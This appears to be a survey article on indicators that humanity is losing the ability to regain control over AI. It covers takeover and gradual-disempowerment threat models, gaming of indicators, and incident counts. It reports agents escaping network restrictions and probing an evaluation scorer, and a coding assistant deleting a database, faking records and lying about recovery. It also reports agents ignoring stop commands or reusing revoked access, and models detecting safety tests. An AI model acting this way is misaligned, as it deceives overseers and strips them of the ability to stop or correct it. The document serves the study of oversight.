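# Indicators that humanity is losing the ability to regain control over AI

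## What it means to be able to regain control over AI

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies have to assess. Much of the concern is about whether the loss would last. A driver whose car skids usually regains control within seconds. Some researchers fear that with AI, people could gradually lose the means of regaining control before any visible disaster, and they have proposed indicators to give warning. An indicator, in this sense, is a quantity or test result that somebody collects repeatedly to track the option to regain control, meaning people's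 practical ability to stop, replace or redirect AI systems later without unacceptable losses, whether or not they use that ability now.

### Definitions of loss of control

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control, including whether it covers cases where control can be regained. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow. This definition includes both temporary and permanent losses of control. Under the EU code, humans have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a consensus review by a large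 group of experts, uses a narrower definition, covering only systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) show how much these two definitions differ using the case of a coding system that deleted an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the EU wording covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, while the Safety Report's wording excludes it because regaining control was simple.

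Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and misaligned goals, found no single usable definition of loss of control, so they sorted scenarios instead. They extracted 40 scenarios from 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to assess. They rated each on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From this they distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

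| Degree | What it covers | Estimated cost | Scenarios (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, hard but possible to contain | Above that, short of existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction | Top of the scale, set at $550 trillion | 4 |

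The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classed a cyberattack on data as nationally important once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. The wiped database is a deviation. In a typical bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance.

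Whether people can regain control over AI depends on persistence, meaning how hard the situation is to interrupt. People remain in charge of what happens next if they can interrupt a very destructive event, but not if nobody can interrupt a mild one. Stix and colleagues split persistence into the difficulty of preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and the difficulty of halting the harmful process it has already started. They treat repair separately, comparing interruption to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall and repair to standing the fallen ones back up.

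Stix and colleagues' vocabulary is more useful here than their graph. They had no direct measure of persistence, so they used estimated economic cost for both severity and persistence, reasoning that whatever takes longer to stop costs more. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both axes. The graph cannot show a condition with low severity and high persistence, which does little visible damage but cannot be reversed, even though people could lose the ability to regain control this way without noticing. Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain.

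### Control now and control later

An organisation can be in full control of its AI system today and still be losing the ability to take control back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an operator who keeps legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because there is no workable alternative. Suppose an electricity company hands the balancing of its network to an AI system, then over ten years lets the old control software lapse and does not replace the engineers who retire. The company still has the right to switch the system off, and the switch works. But using it would cause a blackout, so nobody will use it except in a worse emergency. Sienicki and Sienicki's test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", regardless of any formal right to withdraw it.

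That company is dependent on the AI because it has no substitute ready and would suffer serious loss if the AI were withdrawn. Heavy use alone does not make a company dependent. A second company might run the same system but keep a trained crew with a rehearsed manual procedure. It would lose efficiency if it withdrew the AI, but the loss would be bearable.

Dependence can also make people less willing to shut an AI system down. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety engineering analysis, describes controllers who recognise that a system should go offline but do not act. They may stand to lose revenue, disrupt a vital service or anger powerful investors, or they may have staked their reputations on the project. The harm from withdrawing a system can also grow beyond what money can repair. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical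 model of people handing skills over to AI to predict that a society which has fully delegated a capability cannot recover it through policy alone if the AI later disappears. This is a theoretical prediction rather than an observation.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the capacity to intervene as a function of six things:

C = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

L is the ability to locate the process causing the trouble, O is the ability to observe what it does, A is the availability of someone with effective authority to act, and I is the ability to isolate or interrupt the components. D is how far important functions depend on the system, and B is the independent fallback capacity. The function has no specified form and its terms have no values, so nobody can compute C. A working switch supplies only I, so it is not enough on its own. Spare capacity keeps services running through a shutdown, but extra copies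 of the harmful process make that process harder to stop.

Regaining control over AI also requires someone to decide to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, meaning that people can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to do so. The paper also discusses an incident from the summer of 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped the agents. According to the paper, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded in September that this success gives no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable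 systems.

Control also belongs to particular people or groups. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that one group may have control while another has lost it in the same situation. On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The phrase "people's practical ability" therefore needs to specify which people, because a company or a government might keep the ability to regain control after everyone else had lost it.

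### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which humanity can no longer regain control over AI. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover*, a post that the research group Center on Long-Term Risk published in October 2020, that this moment matters more than the takeover itself. People usually picture a takeover as AI systems in firm political control, ordering humans about. Anyone planning to prevent that needs to know when it becomes too late to change direction, which Kokotajlo thought might be years before the takeover.

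Kokotajlo gave three examples of how the time for action could pass before any AI system seizes power. In one, a highly capable system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, rivals will soon release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. In another, many narrow AI systems run throughout the economy and are so profitable that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the last, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared this to climate change, where effects lag so far behind causes that the time for action can pass well before the damage arrives.

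Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This differs from losing the option to stop, replace or redirect AI. Two of his three examples depend on politics, and political opposition can collapse after a bad enough accident, so people might still be able to use that option in those cases, but only after serious harm. He also allowed that those working to reduce AI risk may lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

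Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a similar threshold, which Gardels reported in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (July 2026). Society crosses it when the time left before AI reaches the level at which humans lose control is shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of controlling it. Russell said that most of the people he talks to believe this has already happened. This is informal testimony, and the belief depends on forecasts of both times. Society could cross back if AI development slowed, because that would lengthen the time left.

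No measurement will directly show the point of no return. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failing to regain control by some date does not prove that the loss is permanent; a claim that it is irreversible needs an explanation of why every realistic way of regaining control would stay closed. Indicators can at best show that those ways are closing, and they are useful only if they do so with some lead time, the interval between a warning reading and the point of no return.

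### Sudden takeover and gradual replacement

Humanity could lose the ability to regain control over AI in a single step. In the scenario that most research on catastrophic AI risk has focused on, AI systems with their own goals act abruptly to secure an advantage that people cannot undo, perhaps after a period of pretending to obey. Every means of control would appear to work until then.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could also lose control of AI without a plot or a sudden jump in capability. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Consumer spending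 makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition drives the change, because firms and states that keep humans in place lose ground to those that do not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which small and apparently sensible decisions make essential infrastructure and markets so dependent on AI that nobody can remove it without risking collapse.

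Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to correct the economy moves the problem elsewhere. A state that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income no longer depends on their work, so they lose the leverage that taxpayers have. They compare this to rentier states, which depend on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their populations. They call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because even the worst regimes of the past depended on human labour and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. An economy and a security service that ran without humans would not have that limit.

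Both the course and the outcome of gradual scenarios are open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. A crash, a war or a popular revolt could send events in quite another direction. Losing relative power also need not make anyone worse off. Aristocrats lost their dominance as industry grew, yet many went on living comfortably, and humans with secure property might do the same beside much richer AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues likewise distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. However, people could live comfortably without being able to regain control, and their property rights would protect them only while somebody who cared about them could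 enforce those rights.

### The evidence each route would leave

A sudden takeover would leave traces in the behaviour of AI systems, though there might be few of them. Somani and colleagues report that researchers have already identified warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, but they caution that models may behave differently when tested. A system waiting to take over would pass tests until it acted, and employment and output figures would look normal, so unambiguous evidence would come only with the takeover itself.

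Gradual replacement of humans by AI would leave plenty of evidence in payrolls, tax receipts and company accounts. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create. This evidence would be hard to interpret, because many of the figures would look the same if AI were making people rich and leaving them in charge. Kulveit and colleagues also expect strong growth to mask the shift in power. Nobody knows how far a share such as labour's could fall before people could no longer regain control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for armed forces, where subtle losses of human control might go undetected until humans have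 already ceded authority.

Years of gradually handing over control to AI systems could also make a sudden loss of control possible. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) introduces the term "state of vulnerability" for a condition in which a highly advanced system has, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. People can create this condition by giving capable systems wide permissions in high-stakes work, and AI systems can create it by widening their own access.

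### Five questions

Whichever route is in play, the state of the option comes down to five questions.

- Can people stop AI systems? Records of systems exceeding their limits bear on this, and so do shutdown tests, planned trials of whether a system actually stops when ordered to.
- Can people live without them? The evidence is the depth of dependence in essential services and the results of fallback tests, in which an operator removes the AI and sees whether the service keeps running.
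- Do AI systems still need people? While humans make the chips and repair the power stations, they have leverage even over a system that ignores the off switch. Self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves with no human labour, would end that.
- Do people still decide? A manager may hold formal authority and approve whatever the system recommends. It also matters how many people hold such authority.
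- Can people still see what is happening? If AI systems compile the statistics and watch the other AI systems, errors or gaming (improving a reading without improving what it is meant to measure) could spoil the evidence on everything else.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. The electricity company can stop its system but cannot operate without it, so being able to stop it is almost useless. A society that could not switch off its AI could still regain control if the AI relied on human technicians, though this would be slow and expensive.

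## What makes an indicator warn in time

Most published figures about AI would not warn anyone that people were losing the ability to regain control over it. An indicator that did so would have to track whether people could still regain control, and not merely how much they use AI. In the earlier example of the electricity company whose network an AI system balances, the number of engineers who could still balance the network by hand, and the date they last did so, are much better indicators than the number of hours the system runs.

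An indicator also has to change while people can still regain control. Such an indicator is called leading, and one that changes only after they have lost that ability is called lagging. For example, a drop in the number of experienced engineers at a power company is a leading indicator, while a blackout that nobody can end by hand is a lagging one.

The other conditions concern how people measure the indicator. They must be able to collect it repeatedly and in the same way each time, which rules out many measures that would need confidential records from thousands of firms. The indicator must also be hard to game, and its data must not come from the AI it monitors. If the balancing system logs how often engineers overrule it, a fault in the system can corrupt the log too.

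These conditions often conflict. The cheapest figures to collect are those that firms already report, but firms can shape what they report. An unannounced test is hard to game, but it costs money and may interrupt a service.

### The timing condition

Four delays separate a change in the world from a response to it. Somebody has to collect the data, publish the result, decide what to do and carry out the decision. A warning comes in time only if

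collection + publication + decision + action < time left

where the time left runs from the moment the quantity reaches the alarm level to the point of no return. The collection delay is easy to overlook. If the quantity reaches the alarm level the day after a yearly survey closes, nobody will find out for a year.

Growth makes the condition much harder to meet. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a total delay of T months, so the alarm level has to be at least that many times lower than the level at which the point of no return arrives.

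Suppose a government runs a yearly survey. In the worst case, it waits 12 months for the next round, then takes two months to publish, three to decide and one to act, for a total of 18 months. If the quantity being measured doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in that time. An alarm set at half the danger level would leave only four months before the quantity reached that level, so the response would come 14 months too late. The table shows the effect of shorter delays.

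| Arrangement | Total delay | Growth before action | Highest safe alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly survey | 18 months | 23-fold | 4% of the danger level |
| Yearly survey, response agreed in advance | 15 months | 13-fold | 7% |
| Quarterly survey | 9 months | 4.8-fold | 21% |
| Quarterly survey, response agreed in advance | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 35% |

A very low alarm level is hard to measure and hard to act on. Suppose the danger level is reached when half of all important decisions go unreviewed. If a survey measured that share once a year, the alarm would have to go off at about 2%. A survey with a margin of error of three percentage points could not distinguish 2% from zero, and a minister who proposed costly measures because of a 2% reading would have trouble persuading anyone.

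The calculation also assumes that the danger level is known, but for most quantities it isn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Kulveit and colleagues, who described the gradual route to losing control, list finding such thresholds among their research priorities. Mistakes about the threshold are serious when growth is fast. If the true danger level is a tenth of the assumed one, the point of no return arrives about 13 months earlier than calculated.

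The four-month doubling time is only illustrative. It comes from the length of task that AI systems can complete, which the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic both recently estimated to be doubling about every four months. Dependence might grow far more slowly, since firms need time to buy systems, retrain staff and let old equipment go. If a quantity doubled only every two years, it would grow by about 70% during the same 18-month delay, and an alarm at 59% of the danger level would be early enough. A share of decisions also cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100%. But it is not safe to assume slow growth before measuring it, and a yearly survey takes several years to produce its first few readings.

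### Goodhart's law and three kinds of gaming

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The regularity holds at first because the measure and the thing of interest share a cause. For example, staff who often practise manual procedures tend both to pass drills and to cope in real emergencies. Once a regulator fines companies for failed drills, a company can prepare for the drill alone, and a pass no longer implies that staff would cope. Indicators of whether people can still regain control over AI are especially vulnerable to this, because a bad reading is supposed to lead to something expensive, such as a pause or a withdrawal.

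The firm being measured has the most obvious motive to game an indicator. It can schedule a drill for a quiet weekend, classify a doubtful case as reviewed, or change the level at which a reading counts as bad. According to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when their models warrant caution and then moved them as competition grew. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026 with a more flexible scheme of nonbinding commitments, according to a review of AI developments by the Swiss business school IMD (2026). A company may have good reasons to move a threshold, and doing so need not involve any false reading. But it has the same effect as gaming if the old threshold would have triggered action and the new one does not.

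Governments may game indicators too, and they are harder to catch because they often run the statistical office. A ministry could count every approval click as a human decision, or stop publishing a data series that has become embarrassing. Military competition makes this more tempting. IMD reported that in January 2026 the US Defense Secretary declared that the Pentagon would become an "AI-first warfighting force". A government with that ambition would have little reason to publish how often officers approve a machine's recommendation without examining it, since the figure would interest both its rivals and its critics.

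The third kind of gaming has no close parallel in economic statistics. An AI system may recognise that it is being measured and behave differently while the measurement lasts. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to *AI safety*, a news page on AIAIAI.FYI. A system can also try to manipulate the scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, points out that OpenAI acknowledged earlier cheating in its report on the incident, and that the cheating was discovered this time only because it had harmed an outside company.

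Firms and governments need some time and coordination to manipulate an indicator, and former employees, auditors and rival agencies may expose them. Fewer people are in a position to expose a model that behaves well only when tested. Measures that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as counts of trained engineers or of spare parts in a warehouse, are therefore valuable even though they cover less.

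### GDP could move too late

Gross domestic product (GDP) looks like a strong candidate for an indicator because statisticians have collected it for decades and a single firm can hardly move it. AI forecasters have often used it to define the changes they expect. Ajeya Cotra described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, and Paul Christiano defined a slow transition as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

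In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo called world GDP "only tenuously and noisily connected" to what matters. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from improvements in AI, and each would follow with its own delay. Anyone who expects them to coincide has to show that the same capabilities cause both and that the delays are similar.

He thought the point of no return would probably come first, and gave several ways this could happen. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction to power, but AI can't automate ordinary jobs until it is cheaper than workers. Growth also requires new factories and products, and established firms and regulations slow it down, while wars and political struggles can be over faster. A misaligned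 system would not need to win power, and might only have to persuade officials that a defective safety method works, which many respected people might already be telling them. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never reaches the wider economy.

Kokotajlo's example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. People elsewhere could do little to reverse this. But in the data he used, world output was still close to its ancient trend, and it began to accelerate strongly only around 1850.

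Criticism has weakened this example. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP* argued that growth was already unusual by 1700, using population data for individual countries, which he considered more robust than estimates of world output. Britain's population had been growing at about 0.14% a year, a rate that would have multiplied it about 4,000-fold over the 6,000 years before AD 1000. The standard estimates for that period are roughly 50-fold. Kokotajlo replied that an observer at the time could still have mistaken this growth for recovery from earlier disasters, but conceded that the industrial revolution supported his case less than he had thought.

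According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI would shorten product development enough for firms to deploy each generation of systems in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. The disagreement is largely about whether deployment can keep up with research. GDP might give some warning if it can, but otherwise will give none.

Other replies gave reasons to expect GDP to respond late, or even in the wrong direction. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Against GDP* quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring and may at first reduce output and productivity. Another noted that a hostile AI system might avoid payments, for instance by manipulating people into working for it, and so leave no trace in GDP. *Extreme GDP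 growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of sectors such as housing and medicine, so that even very capable tools don't make people much richer.

Kokotajlo allowed that the point of no return could coincide with faster GDP growth or come years after it. This is most plausible on the gradual route, where AI replaces people through the economy. Even there, strong growth could mask the loss of control, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

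### The AI Safety Clock

IMD's *AI Safety Clock* shows, in minutes to midnight, how near humanity is to a point where "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could cause significant harm. IMD uses that term for highly capable AI systems that act without human oversight. The school launched the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. In September 2025, IMD (2025) moved it forward four minutes to 20, the largest single change until then. In March 2026 it moved another two minutes, to 18.

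IMD judges AI on sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how far it works without people) and execution (how far it can act on the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons). It also considers regulation, which it thinks could slow the clock or turn it back. Its staff use desk research, expert opinion and a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. IMD moved the clock in March for reasons including four major model releases in 25 days, the spread of AI agents in business software, robots entering factories, and military adoption.

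Some of these developments affect whether humans could regain control, notably the embedding of AI in critical infrastructure, but the clock also counts developments that do not. A better model moves it towards midnight even if nobody relies on that model, and the published method does not assess whether a hospital or a power company could carry on without AI. Outsiders cannot recompute a setting because the dashboard is proprietary. A minute on the clock also doesn't correspond to any set amount of time, so a reader cannot tell whether 18 minutes means decades or months.

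IMD compares predicting uncontrolled AI to "placing a bet on the lottery" and describes its clock as a way of informing the public and business leaders. The clock does well on some of the conditions because it is easy to publish and no AI company reports the score. IMD's account of what might move the clock next is closer to an indicator than the clock itself. It includes the appearance of agent systems that operate continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, and investigators could in principle count such systems.

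### Adoption is not disempowerment

Other projects report separate figures, which are easier to check than a single clock setting. The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* gathers measures of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with news, for people concerned about gradual disempowerment. However, this influence grows whenever AI does more, even when people can still do without it.

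The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everybody had AI write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would welcome being able to accomplish more. The post mainly suggests keeping adoption figures but interpreting them alongside other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in the sector concerned. It also suggests asking whether people can predict how a system will behave, whether they report feeling disempowered, and whether reviewers approve AI decisions without really checking them. Researchers could test the last by planting errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

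Each of these supplements has weaknesses. A commenter on the post observed that planted errors mostly represent failures somebody already expects. They also don't reveal when reviewers spot a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability, or when organisations respond too slowly to a problem their reviewers have correctly identified.

Self-reports have a more serious problem, which is that people may approve of AI conversations that put their judgment at risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated,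 those flagged as moderately or severely risky received more approval than average. Users who liked such a conversation might well tell an interviewer that AI had helped them.

In the same feedback data, the share of moderately or severely risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause, because the kind of user who leaves feedback may also have changed. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which holds the conversations and developed the analysis tool, so outsiders would need the company's cooperation to repeat the measurement. The study still shows that harmful reliance can be measured directly on a large scale, at least by a company with access to the data.

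Even a flawless version of this study would not measure whether people could still regain control. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people in a given situation, not by the capacities they retain. By their definition, somebody who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Yet that lost skill is what matters for whether people could manage without satellites. Similarly, a programmer who delegates all her code to AI may be more productive than ever and unable to repair any of it if the AI is withdrawn.

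Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. Disempowerment is permanent, they say, only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. They represent human agency by a number between 0 and 1, but this is only shorthand, since a single score would not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

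A more formal approach compares what people achieve with AI to what they could have achieved without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation, its index at time t is

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is the value the person could have secured without the adviser. E[V(t)] is the expected value of how the person behaves after taking advice for a period. Both use the person's original goals, so the index rises when advice leaves the person worse off by those goals. The paper also tracks what the person could still secure by ignoring the advice. That amount can shrink as the adviser's influence grows, even if the person's goals stay the same, and it resembles the option to regain control more closely than the index does. The model doesn't cover changes in the goals themselves, or the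 practical difficulty that nobody can observe what a particular person, let alone a country, would have achieved without AI.

To judge whether people could still regain control, investigators would have to supplement the adoption figure by asking how long an organisation could keep working if it withdrew the AI, how much worse its service would be, and how long it would take to rebuild the missing capacity. These questions differ from the additions the forum post proposes. The answers would be more reliable if the organisation had tried working without the AI.

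Loss of individual skill might show up earlier than organisational dependence, since an organisation can usually cope while a few of its staff forget how to do something. Another forum post, *I started with a workplace question*, proposes studying first how people come to depend on AI for their thinking, and then how these effects add up until staff are formally accountable but less able to exercise control. That would require measures of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people retain over them, with thresholds for both. Nobody will know how much warning a loss of individual skill gives until someone has followed the same organisations for several years.

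## Counts of incidents in which AI systems exceed their limits

One way to watch for a loss of control is to count the times AI systems break their instructions or get round restrictions. These counts are mainly evidence about whether people can stop AI systems. They come from ordinary use, where a system is less likely to behave unusually well than in a test.

### Indications and warning

After the Second World War, US intelligence analysts developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate threats such as missile launches and military build-ups. They decided in advance which developments would precede an attack, then looked for evidence of them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied the method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, after discussions with AI companies and researchers. They define an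 indicator as a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour. Their seven indicators are therefore kinds of behaviour, not quantities measured repeatedly.

| Indicator | Behaviour | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records, invented justifications |
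| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing operators or other AI systems to get round controls | Behaviour that varies with how susceptible the target is |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Answers that differ between tests and real use, or between types of user |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
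| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond the system's limits | Unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Success in training, then failure or harm in new settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release | Unlogged changes to the model, slow declines in truthfulness |

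Goal misgeneralisation is the least familiar of these. In one experiment, researchers trained a system on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the system ignored it and carried on to the right. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also use this indicator for a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files. Insecure code is a real problem, but it is weak evidence that people are losing control of AI, since the programmer can still fix the code or stop using the tool.

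The framework has five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications, even in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to one indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different deployments; two or more indicators in one system; indicators becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
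| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrections fail; harm at scale |

The reading rises first as incidents spread from the laboratory into real use, then as several indicators appear together, and finally as corrections stop working. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the framework, said that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can in theory be reversed. People can still change course at Level 3, but that ability may start to break down at Level 4.

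The criteria for Level 4 don't measure whether people can still regain control. In one case, a coding assistant deleted a database, created over 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Stix and colleagues class what appears to be the same deletion as only a deviation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, self-preservation and scheming in the case. It also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it meets most of the Level 4 criteria, yet they describe it as isolated and quickly contained.

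Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. By their criteria it is at least 2, because they report indications in real use as well as in research. Whether it is 2, 3 or 4 depends on what counts as "sporadic" or "widespread", and the framework gives no number for either word.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, counts incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds the observatory, which searches the social network X for users' evidence of AI systems misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the results for October 2025 to March 2026.

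They first collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A more capable model then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and for which a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an innocent one. A score of 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. Of the scored posts, 895 received at least a 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

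Some of these incidents directly concern control. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop. Another took over a different agent's account to continue posting on a chat service after its operator revoked its access. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored only 5. The highest score was 8, given to one incident in which an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it.

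The Observatory uses the term "loss of control" loosely. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that it counts any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. In one such case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for an Australian gym class to make room for its user.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Eastern Eye reported more than 300 for July 2026, almost twice the June figure, and more than 1,600 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called the July figure a record, but there had already been 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the Observatory counted in the same way throughout, the monthly number must have fallen by about half between March and June, so the July increase was a rebound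 from a low month.

According to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the Observatory also reported that the share of incidents in its more serious categories was rising, especially for deception. Most incidents still did not cause great harm.

### Counting from the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much broader count, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It draws on reputable international news outlets through a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor was adding about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

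That is close to the Observatory's monthly peak, but the two counts cover different things. The OECD monitor includes harm of every kind, much of which people cause deliberately, so its total could double without any AI system disobeying instructions. Researchers at MIT found that about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, a separate project that also relies heavily on news, involve systems that generate video, voices or images. TIME reported that malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, had grown the most, rising eightfold since 2022.

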